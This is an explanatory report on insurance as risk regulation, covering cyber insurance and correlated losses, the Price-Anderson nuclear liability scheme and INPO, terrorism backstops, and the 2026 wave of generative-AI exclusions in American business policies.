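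Basing premiums on revenue helps where harm grows with sales, but it would do less about dangers that arise before a product is on sale. An AI developer earns nothing from a model it is still training, so the training would not raise its premium, however risky it was.

Wolff has since taken a somewhat milder view, writing in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that cyber insurers gave better security advice as they gathered more data, and that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price. Trout agrees about disclosure and credits breach notification laws with turning insurers' attention from hiding incidents to preventing them. They now disagree mainly about how much insurers would do with the information.

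### Whether insured companies suffer fewer attacks

If insurers improve companies' security more than being insured weakens it, companies should suffer fewer or smaller losses after buying a policy. Few studies have tested this, and the most alarming result comes from a study with a weak design.

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) tested whether large and medium-sized listed American companies with cyber insurance were more likely to suffer a breach, allowing for differences in size, debt, industry and other characteristics. It counted a company as insured if its annual report mentioned cyber insurance. The odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured companies as for uninsured ones. The study had only 547 observations, however, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to more than 6.

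The companies most at risk may simply have been the ones that bought insurance. In the broker's records, companies with past incidents or poor security scores were more likely to have a policy. Oyima-Antseleve acknowledges that the correlation does not prove that insurance caused the breaches, but suspects that insured companies neglected their defences. In support of this, uninsured companies facing greater risk spent more on overheads and research, a rough stand-in for security spending, while insured ones did not, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

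A better test follows the same companies before and after they buy a policy. *MythBusters*, a 2026 study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen, did this with more than ten years of records from Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion. It matched companies whose risk had changed in similar ways over time, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that never did. After the purchase, there was no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The study of broker records that Ning describes also found no sign that buying insurance made companies less secure or more likely to have an incident.

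Marsh earns commission on cyber policies, so it had an interest in this answer. The two studies may also draw on the same broker's records, in which case they are not independent. Still, they are better evidence than the comparison of annual reports. They are evidence against the claim that cyber insurance makes companies careless, but they do not show that it makes companies safer. The simplest reading is that insurers' requirements roughly offset the moral hazard their cover creates, which Abraham and Schwarcz call damage control.

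Claims of a larger benefit rest on weaker evidence. Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2023* (2023), a survey by a research company, found fewer breaches among insured organisations, but the survey cannot separate the effect of insurance from the habits of the organisations that buy it. A security company's survey found that 76% of companies had spent more on security in order to apply for cover. That suggests a real effect on spending, though the firm that ran the survey sells security products and did not measure whether attacks became rarer. According to Britain's cybersecurity agency, British organisations with the basic controls in the government's Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that sign up are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of that gap.

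Insurance could also change the size of losses, which the Marsh study did not examine. Insurers keep lists of investigators and lawyers who can start work within hours, which a small company would struggle to arrange for itself during an attack. In the theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance usually leads a company to put less effort into preventing a breach but more into limiting the damage afterwards. But security companies report that attackers look for a victim's insurance policy to help decide how much ransom to demand.

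### Why correlated losses need so much capital

Correlated losses are a greater danger in cyber insurance than in fire insurance, because companies on different continents run the same operating systems and rent computers from the same few cloud providers. A flaw in one product can cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million a year whether or not the losses are connected, but the connection makes a great difference to how far a bad year can depart from that average. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If *n* is the number of policies, *σ²* the variance of claims on one policy, and *ρ* the correlation between any two policies, then:

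Variance of total claims = *nσ²* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ²*

For one policy, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1 million)², or 0.0099 in units of ($1 million)². If claims are independent, *ρ* is zero and the second term disappears, so the total variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about $3.1 million.

Now suppose the correlation is 0.1. When one policyholder has a claim, the chance that any other has one in the same year rises from 1% to about 11%. Each of the 1,000 policies is correlated with the other 999, so the second term adds 1,000 × 999 × 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 989. The total variance is about 999, and the standard deviation is $31.6 million, ten times as large as before.

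Selling more policies solves the problem only if the claims are independent.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1.0 million | $3.3 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $3.1 million | $31.6 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $9.9 million | $315 million |

If claims are independent, the standard deviation of total claims falls from about 100% of expected claims to 10% as an insurer grows from 100 policies to 10,000. If the correlation between claims is 0.1, it stays above 300% however many policies the insurer sells.

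An insurer has to hold enough capital to pay claims in a very bad year. With 1,000 independent policies, claims would exceed $19 million less than once in 200 years, so $10 million of premiums and $9 million of capital would be enough for almost any year. If claims are correlated, the amount needed depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose the source is a single event, such as an attack on a common operating system, that has a 1% chance of happening each year. To produce a correlation of 0.1 with the same expected claims, the event would have to hit about a third of the policyholders. The insurer would then pay about $7 million in an ordinary year and $323 million in the year of the attack.

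To survive that year, the insurer would need more than $300 million of capital in addition to its premiums. If investors wanted an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, customers would have to pay roughly $30 million a year on top of the $10 million that covers expected claims. Many would refuse to pay four times their expected losses. The insurer could instead hold less capital and risk failing in such a year, exclude the shared event from its policies, or sell less cover.

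The insurer could learn little about this danger from past claims. It would have a 90% chance of going ten years without the event, and in each of those years its claims would be below the long-run average. If it set its prices from those ten years, it would charge about a third too little and still appear to be doing well.

Reinsurers can spread some of this risk, but a worldwide attack would hit the insurers they cover at the same time. In *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024) used a 2017 change in American tax law to study how insurers finance cyber cover. The change affected reinsurance that American insurers bought from foreign companies in their own corporate group. The researchers found that insurers relied mainly on capital from within the group, which limits how much cover the market can supply.

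### Claims since 2017

WannaCry, in May 2017, and NotPetya, in June, showed how widely attacks exploiting a single flaw in Windows could spread. WannaCry reached computers in some 150 countries, but a researcher found a way to stop it on the first day, and many of its victims, including Britain's National Health Service, had no cyber insurance. It seems to have cost insurers much less than NotPetya, which Trout says did about $10 billion of damage in all.

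The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, and the food company Mondelez claimed $100 million. Both claimed on property policies, which insurers had written with fires and storms in mind. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. As Oyima-Antseleve recounts, a New Jersey court ruled for Merck because the attack involved no declared war and no soldiers. Insurers had been covering a large shared risk without charging for it.

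American cyber policies had a loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, so insurers paid out about a third of their premiums in claims. Cyber insurance looked very profitable in the year of one of the most expensive cyber attacks in history, partly because two of the largest known claims were made under other kinds of policy. The low ratio encouraged insurers to sell more cover, but it is very weak evidence of whether they had enough capital to pay for a loss that hit many policyholders at once.

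The next losses were correlated in a different way. Ransomware attacks increased sharply in 2019 and 2020 as criminal groups used a profitable method against one company after another. Claims rose across the market at once, though no single flaw was responsible. Figures that American insurers file with regulators show the loss ratio rising to about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums and became stricter about security.

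Trout describes cyber loss ratios as well controlled since then. This shows that insurers can recover from a bad surprise, but not how much their security requirements helped, because raising premiums also lowers the ratio. Doubling every premium would cut a loss ratio of 66% to 33% even if claims stayed the same.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. An early estimate reported by Cybersecurity Dive put insured losses at about $1 billion, while Trout puts the total cost of such outages in the tens of billions. Insurers therefore probably paid for only a small part of the damage, partly because policies covering supplier failures usually pay for attacks and less often for mistakes.

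CrowdStrike's main product is endpoint detection, one of the precautions that insurers now require. The requirement probably prevents many separate attacks, but it also leads policyholders to install similar software from a few large suppliers, so an error by one supplier can affect many companies at once. An insurer that required every AI company to use the same safety tool would run the same risk.

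### What insurers now exclude

Insurers have dealt with correlated losses mainly by refusing to cover them. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber policies usually exclude war, terrorism and government-backed attacks, as well as failures of power, gas and telephone networks. Some insurers will cover hostile acts by a state that fall short of war, but proving who was behind an attack is often difficult. Policy limits are low, and some large companies cannot buy enough cover. The Bank for International Settlements' *Cyber insurance unpacked* also identifies unclear cover, pricing and the build-up of shared losses as continuing problems.

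The exclusions protect insurers' ability to pay ordinary claims, but they also mean insurers gain nothing by persuading customers to buy backup generators.

Companies have become more dependent on shared suppliers. Attackers got in through an outside technology supplier in 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024, up from 10.9% in 2020. Many businesses also rely on the same AI model.

AI may also make attacks more correlated. Pain and Romanosky describe how criminals can use it to write malicious code, personalise fraudulent emails and search automatically for weak systems. If a group that once needed days of skilled work for each target can attack hundreds at once, a newly discovered flaw will produce more claims before companies can fix it. By early 2026 this danger had not pushed up the price of cyber insurance, which had been falling for about two years. AI's effect on claims will be hard to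 measure, because insurers can often tell that an attacker got in but not whether AI helped.

Cyber insurers have asked the US government several times for a backstop against catastrophic attacks. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the difficulty has been deciding which attacks would count as catastrophic and what insurers would have to do in return.

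## Nuclear insurance and accidents too large for the market

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, but electricity companies held back because insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a bad accident might do. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to buy what private insurance they could, promised government money for damage above that, and capped the total that victims could claim.

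### Why insurers would not cover more

Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which each company took a fixed share of every policy. The pool could cover $60 million of damage from one accident, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million of coverage. These figures come from *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

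A car insurer can base its prices on thousands of crashes a year and pay for them from thousands of premiums, but the nuclear pool had only a handful of reactors and no accidents to learn from. Similar pools insured the reactors themselves against damage. McClure (1972) pointed out in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* that one accident could cost these pools more than twice the premiums they had earned in thirteen years. The insurers had made a substantial profit in that time but still refused to lower their rates.

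After more than sixty years of experience, insurers still offer no more coverage per nuclear site than they did in 1957, adjusted for inflation. The limit was $60 million then, or about $546 million in 2019 dollars, and is $500 million today. However, ANI's members have become more willing to keep the risk themselves. They held 66% of it in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, and passed the rest to reinsurers.

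### Who pays after an accident

Under the original Act, insurers covered the first $60 million of damage to the public and the government covered the next $500 million. Victims could claim no more than $560 million in total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer with a charge on reactor owners. If any large reactor had an accident, the owners of all large reactors would share the damage above the insurance limit. The government's layer shrank as more reactors opened, and it disappeared in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes similar layers for catastrophic AI losses.

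The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the present amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners pay an equal share for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is still too little, they pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The three amounts total about $16.3 billion. Above that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help.

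| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | All reactor owners pay | Charge per reactor | Left unpaid unless Congress acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47 million | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $33.7 billion |

The cost of the worst American nuclear accident so far stayed well within the insurers' layer of coverage. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pool had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Its adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, which some did.

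In the $5 billion accident, the company whose reactor failed would pay $47 million, the same as the owner of the best-run reactor in the country. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would pay $474 million. Owners would have several years to pay because the law also limits the annual charge, which was capped at about $20.5 million per reactor in 2020.

The $50 billion accident is within the range that reactor owners have calculated. They had to estimate the cost of severe accidents when they applied to renew their licences, and their worst cases ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion in damage beyond the site. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost more than $200 billion.

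Because reactor owners share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety, as members of the shipowners' mutual clubs did. Unlike the owner of a good ship, a reactor owner cannot leave the scheme for cheaper cover, so adverse selection is not a problem. But owners of safe and unsafe reactors pay the same charge (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so it does little to reward an owner for taking more care.

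### What the insurers' inspections are worth

ANI's own engineers inspect plants during design, construction and operation. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, they use the inspections to set prices and recommend ways to prevent accidents. A reactor's premium depends on its type, size, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually matter most, and an owner can hardly change either once the plant is running. The engineers' findings go into a rating factor that can add a surcharge. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's findings and with a private safety index, so ANI seems able to tell better plants from worse ones.

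But the surcharge cannot be much of an incentive, because the premiums are small. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025. ANI sets aside roughly three-quarters of each premium for claims and returns what is left after ten years. In 2018 it returned 92% of what it had set aside in 2008. At that rate, the owner would get back about $760,000 of its $1.1 million. Even if a bad inspection added 20% to the premium, the owner would pay an extra $220,000 a year, whereas the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million. The refund also depends on the whole industry's claims, so a careful owner gets back the same share of its premium as a careless one.

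American Nuclear Insurers would have much more influence if it threatened to refuse cover. It runs the only American pool for nuclear liability, and reactor owners must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they could pay for an accident in order to operate. The law accepts alternatives to a policy, such as self-insurance, but owners have always bought policies.

Trout cites evidence that insurers understood the danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

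This may give the insurers too much credit. Premiums must also cover expenses and capital held against a disaster, so a high premium can reflect caution as well as a forecast. Since 1981, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident of this kind. At the accident rate the insurers estimated, there should have been about ten. Either plants became much safer after 1981 or the insurers' estimate was too high.

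### The owners' insurer and inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its site. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for this at each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by electricity companies, sells this insurance. NEIL also reinsured 27% of ANI's liability policies in 2019, so the owners were bearing part of the first layer too.

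AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, reports that NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium after heavy losses, although it has never done so. The shipowners' clubs could also call on their members for money, but NEIL makes sure its members can pay by requiring each one to keep a good credit rating or provide collateral. NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses, and it aims to hold enough money to pay for two of the largest losses it covers.

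The electricity companies also set up their own inspection body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It has about 300 permanent staff and borrows others from its members, so a plant's inspectors usually include people who run similar plants. They give the plant a numerical score and list what it must improve. If the plant's owner does not respond, INPO can go to the owner's chief executive, then to the owner's board, and finally suspend the owner's membership. INPO had never needed to suspend a member when it published its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), which warns that suspension would limit the owner's ability to get insurance.

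INPO has the same weakness as a classification society because the companies it inspects pay for it. Their chief executives also sit on its board. But a reactor owner who dislikes an inspection cannot turn to a rival body. The nuclear power advocate Jack Devanney regards this monopoly as a fault because INPO has no reason to weigh the cost of its demands. He notes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium.

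INPO's scores clearly affect insurance, but their effect on its price is less certain. INPO lets NEIL read its reports, and NEIL checks them for anything that might make a member uninsurable. There is no formula in INPO's account linking a plant's score to its premium. ANI's rating factor agrees fairly well with INPO's index, but that could be because ANI's and INPO's engineers notice the same faults.

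When the owners founded INPO, the charge on all of them had existed for four years without leading them to inspect one another. Three Mile Island did not trigger the charge, because the claims never reached the second layer. The owners seem to have acted because they saw that an accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, still gives this reason in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Trout's list of distortions includes an industry's shared reputation, which the companies dealt with themselves in this case.

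### Whether the plants became safer

By most measures, American nuclear plants became safer. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the typical plant produced over 91%, and most had no such shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. INPO compiled these figures, and some measure reliability as much as safety. But the NRC's own records also show improvement. In the decade to 2020, events that could have led to core damage became rarer in six of the eight categories it tracks and held steady in the other two.

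It is much harder to say who deserves the credit. The NRC writes binding rules, licenses reactors and can shut them down, which neither INPO nor an insurer can do. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) describes the NRC's oversight process as the agency's basis for ensuring safety. Under that process, inspectors made 422 findings in 2019, more than 99% of them minor. INPO sets higher targets than the law requires and examines matters the NRC usually leaves alone, such as how a company's head office manages its plants. The NRC also relies on an INPO programme to accredit plants' training.

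The NRC, INPO and the insurers all inspected the same plants over the same decades, so there are no plants without insurers to compare them with. Premiums are small, so they probably explain little of the improvement. The threat of losing cover may have mattered more, mostly by making INPO's demands harder to ignore.

Even this much inspection could miss serious corrosion. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten into the steel lid of its reactor vessel. INPO blamed a poor safety culture at the plant, which had been an INPO member all along.

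### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The economist Anthony Heyes argued in 2002 that the Price-Anderson Act had largely freed individual operators from liability for damage beyond their sites. A precaution that reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by one in a million would be worth $50,000 a year to the public. But it would save the owner of a single reactor only $166 a year in expected charges, because the owner would have to pay at most $166 million.

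A meltdown would also destroy the owner's reactor, which gives the owner a strong reason to prevent one. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about 23 times the $42 million that insurers paid to the public. But without an NRC requirement, an owner would have little financial reason to pay for precautions that protect only the public, such as a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan.

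Abolishing the cap would change incentives less than the example suggests, because a company that owned only one reactor could not pay $50 billion and so would be judgment-proof for most of the damage. Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay a charge of more than $50 million per reactor in one year. The cap probably reduces care most at large companies, which have more to lose.

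Arceneaux and colleagues describe the Act's cost to the public as negligible, which is true of the money spent so far. But a promise to limit liability for a rare disaster costs nothing until the disaster happens. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing the $50 billion accident, the unpaid $33.7 billion would be an expected loss of $337,000 per reactor a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be almost $3.4 million, about three times the premium for a single-reactor site. Nobody knows the true figure, and a private insurer would charge more than the expected loss because it would have to hold so much capital.

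Defenders of the liability cap reply that without it there would have been no industry to insure. Both electricity companies and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power without some limit on liability, though they had reason to say so because they benefited from the limit. Critics can also respond that an industry that cannot pay for its own accidents may not be worth having. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), from a free-market research institute, argues for letting the market decide insurance and safety without government incentives.

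The Act does at least give victims a large fund to claim from, which in 2020 was bigger than the private funds of the next ten countries combined. Since 1966, victims of a serious accident have not had to prove fault. An insurer therefore has little to gain by hiding evidence of carelessness, the way cyber insurers' lawyers sometimes did. Congress has extended the Act until the end of 2065.

### Terrorism and the pandemic

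Nuclear insurers feared a catastrophic accident from the start and limited how much they would pay for one. Trout argues that insurers generally price such foreseen risks competently, even with little data, but do badly with risks they have not imagined. Nuclear insurers' pricing is largely untested. By the end of 2018, ANI had collected about $2.5 billion in premiums and paid about $522 million in claims and expenses. A single accident that reached the policy limit at the time would have cost another $450 million.

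Terrorism is a clear case of a risk that insurers failed to price. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

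Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which created a federal backstop. If an attack meets the Act's conditions, each insurer pays its losses up to a deductible, and the government reimburses part of what it pays beyond that.

Government backing changed the terrorism coverage ANI offered. ANI's policies covered terrorism, which led several members to leave the pool after the attacks. ANI then replaced the separate terrorism limits for each site with a single limit for the whole industry, so that attacks on several plants at once could not exhaust its money. It restored the separate limits once the government had agreed to share the losses, and would probably return to a single limit if the backstop ended.

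Business interruption insurance pays a company for income it loses when it has to close. In 2020 governments closed businesses across whole countries at once, which insurers had not foreseen. Many insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, but some lost that argument in court and had to pay.

Trout also blames the pandemic for the jump in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021, because people working from home were easier to attack. That can only be part of the explanation, since ransomware attacks were already increasing sharply in 2019. Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well. They had studied past epidemics for years, and some regulators had required them to hold capital in case of another one.

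## AI exclusions in business insurance

When companies began using chatbots, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. If an AI system caused a kind of loss that the policy covered, the insurer usually had to pay, although it had charged nothing for the AI risk. Insurers call this silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking. Merck's claim on its property policies after the NotPetya cyberattack was a later and expensive example of silent cyber.

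A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover losses caused by it. For example, some cyber policies cover the actions of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover damage caused by an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own), and the company may not discover this until it makes a claim.

Insurers have little idea how much AI risk they have taken on this way. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market which found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI. It also cites a reinsurance broker's finding that general liability insurers did not price AI risks at all. Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber in 2019 by ordering its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber risk. An insurer that has to state this can either charge for the risk or exclude it. Many large American insurers have begun by asking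 regulators for permission to exclude AI risk.

### The wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most American insurers use. Its commercial general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy.

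In January 2026 ISO introduced optional AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints the forms. CG 40 47 removes cover under both Coverage A and Coverage B for harm "arising out of" generative AI, while CG 40 48 removes it only under Coverage B. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate cover for injuries and damage caused by products and finished work.

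All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition could be read broadly. Lyons gives the example of a vision system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective parts. Its only output might be "pass" or "fail", and courts may have to decide whether that counts as a response.

The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If the estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse to pay, even if AI played only a small part.

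W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for three other kinds of policy. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's managers, errors and omissions insurance covers bad professional work, and fiduciary insurance covers mismanaged employee benefit plans. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion applies even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

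### A false statement about a rival

Suppose an online heater shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that a rival's heaters have been recalled for causing fires, and the rival sues for $2 million. In a real case, the company Wolf River is suing Google for $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search summaries.

If the shop's general liability policy does not mention AI, this is an ordinary defamation claim under Coverage B. The insurer would normally pay for lawyers and for any damages up to the policy limit. With either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached, the insurer could refuse to pay. This would be true whether the shop had built the chatbot or bought it, according to *The AI Coverage Gap*, a guide to the forms by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

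The same chatbot could lead to other lawsuits, and the exclusions affect them differently.

| Lawsuit | Policy that would usually pay | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival sues the shop for defamation | Shop's general liability | Excluded | Excluded | Not meant for this policy |
| A customer sues the shop after the chatbot's bad advice causes a fire | Shop's general liability | Excluded | Still covered | Not meant for this policy |
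| The shop sues the chatbot's supplier | Supplier's errors and omissions | Not meant for this policy | Not meant for this policy | Excluded |
| Investors sue the shop's directors for failing to supervise the chatbot | Shop's D&O | Not meant for this policy | Not meant for this policy | Excluded |

The shop would probably recover little from its supplier in any case. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to each customer to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. If the shop had paid $6,000, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $2 million. OpenAI and several other suppliers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against defamation claims.

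Berkley's exclusion also applies to "alleged" use of AI. If an employee wrote the false statement without AI, but an investor wrongly claimed in a lawsuit that the chatbot had written it, that accusation might be enough for the insurer to refuse the directors' claim. ISO's forms do not mention alleged use, although American courts often look at the accusations in a lawsuit to decide whether an insurer must pay for the defence.

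Small differences in wording can also decide a claim. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a real policy whose exclusion applies to actual or alleged use of generative AI "by the insured". DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a briefing for the Lloyd's market, includes an exclusion that applies to use "by any person or entity". If an employee had copied the false statement from an AI-written article on another company's website, the second exclusion would apply, but the first probably would not.

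### How many policies have changed

American insurers have to file most new policy wording with each state's regulator. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to CSIS, which cites the news site The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that asked.

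The approval rate was much lower in a wider set of filings. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. Between January and late April, regulators approved about 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%. Most of the rest were presumably still pending, or in states where an insurer can use a form unless the regulator objects in time. The two figures therefore need not conflict, and both suggest that regulators rarely refused. When regulators objected, it was often because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI properly.

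The newest detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. A year earlier there had been none. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) used the same 2,369 records, but these are records of filings, not policies. A filing gives an insurer permission to use a form in one state, where it may attach the form to every policy or to none. AIG, for example, obtained permission but told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion.

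Nobody seems to know how many policies have changed. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. That month, panellists at an event run by the broker Willis said explicit AI exclusions were still rare in D&O insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). The policy Haynes Boone quotes shows that some businesses do have them.

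Counting exclusions also misses other ways of reducing cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to set lower limits for AI losses in cyber, professional and D&O policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, also a law firm's guide, warns that insurers may narrow cover by changing definitions or the questions on an application form.

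About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the main policy's limit, so businesses are likely to lose cover for their largest claims first. If the heater shop had $1 million of ordinary cover and an umbrella policy with an AI exclusion, its insurers would pay $1 million of the rival's $2 million claim and the shop would pay the rest.

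### Thousands of businesses using one model

Insurers' main reason for excluding AI is that thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". As with the shared event in the cyber insurance example, selling more policies would not make such losses easier to bear.

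Some uses of AI can expose many companies to the same kind of loss. If a supplier's update made a model falsely report product recalls, every shop that passed the model's answers straight to customers might start defaming its rivals on the same day. An attacker who found a way to make one company's AI agent reveal private data could try the same method on every other company using that agent.

It fits other uses less well. Many law firms might use the same model to draft contracts, but the model's mistakes would harm a client only if a lawyer also missed them. The losses would differ between clients and emerge at different times. A business can also stay on an older version of a model until others have tried the new one, or limit its chatbot to approved answers.

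Safeguards like these make losses more independent only if the safeguards do not share a weakness. Suppose a faulty update would cause claims against 300 of the 1,000 businesses using a model. If each business checks the model's output in its own way and misses one fault in ten, about 30 of them will face claims. If they all buy the same filter, and it has a 10% chance of failing completely, the average is still 30, but there is a 90% chance that none will face claims and a 10% chance that all 300 will.

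CSIS overstates the difference between cyber losses and losses from a faulty model when it argues that each company's own computer systems limit how far the former spread and that nothing similar limits the latter. CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled millions of computers run by separate companies, and a model's mistakes often have to get past a deployer's staff and filters before they harm anyone.

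Insurers also point to the increase in AI-related lawsuits, which a Gallagher study found rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But many of these cases concern patents, copyright or privacy, and they mostly challenge what particular companies did. They are evidence that claims may become common, which is a reason to charge higher premiums, but they are weak evidence about whether thousands will arrive at once. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

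The exclusions are also broader than fear of correlated losses would justify. The contractor's bad estimate is a single mistake on one job, yet CG 40 47 could exclude it. An insurer could instead cap its total payments for any one fault in a model, much as the shipping clubs' reinsurers cap what they pay each year for cyber attacks. Single mistakes would stay covered, but the insurer would have to work out which claims came from the same fault, which could be difficult and expensive.

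### Whether refusing cover improves safety

Gregory Allen of CSIS calls the exclusions regulation "by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes AI requires no precautions, unlike a fire insurer that makes buildings safer by requiring sprinklers. The heater shop would lose its cover even if it tested its chatbot every week. Allen fears that many businesses will treat AI they cannot insure as if it were banned. Businesses could also lose work because of the exclusions. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that a gap in cover may put a builder in breach of a client's insurance requirements. CSIS recommends licensed private auditors as part of the remedy, and Fathom, which sponsored its research, promotes them.

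Comparing the exclusions to a ban is probably too strong. Most small and medium-sized businesses use computers without cyber insurance. In a survey that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors said in 2026 that AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% a year earlier, though many may not have known about the new exclusions.

Exclusions may also make some businesses more careful. Under silent cover, as with the flat premium in the example at the start, the shop pays the same however carelessly it uses AI. With an exclusion, a shop that can afford to pay for its mistakes has a reason to test its chatbot. On the baseline that Abraham and Schwarcz use, this is the care it would have taken without insurance. A judgment-proof shop would have much less reason to take care, and the rival might never be paid. A shop that has not noticed the exclusion will not change anything.

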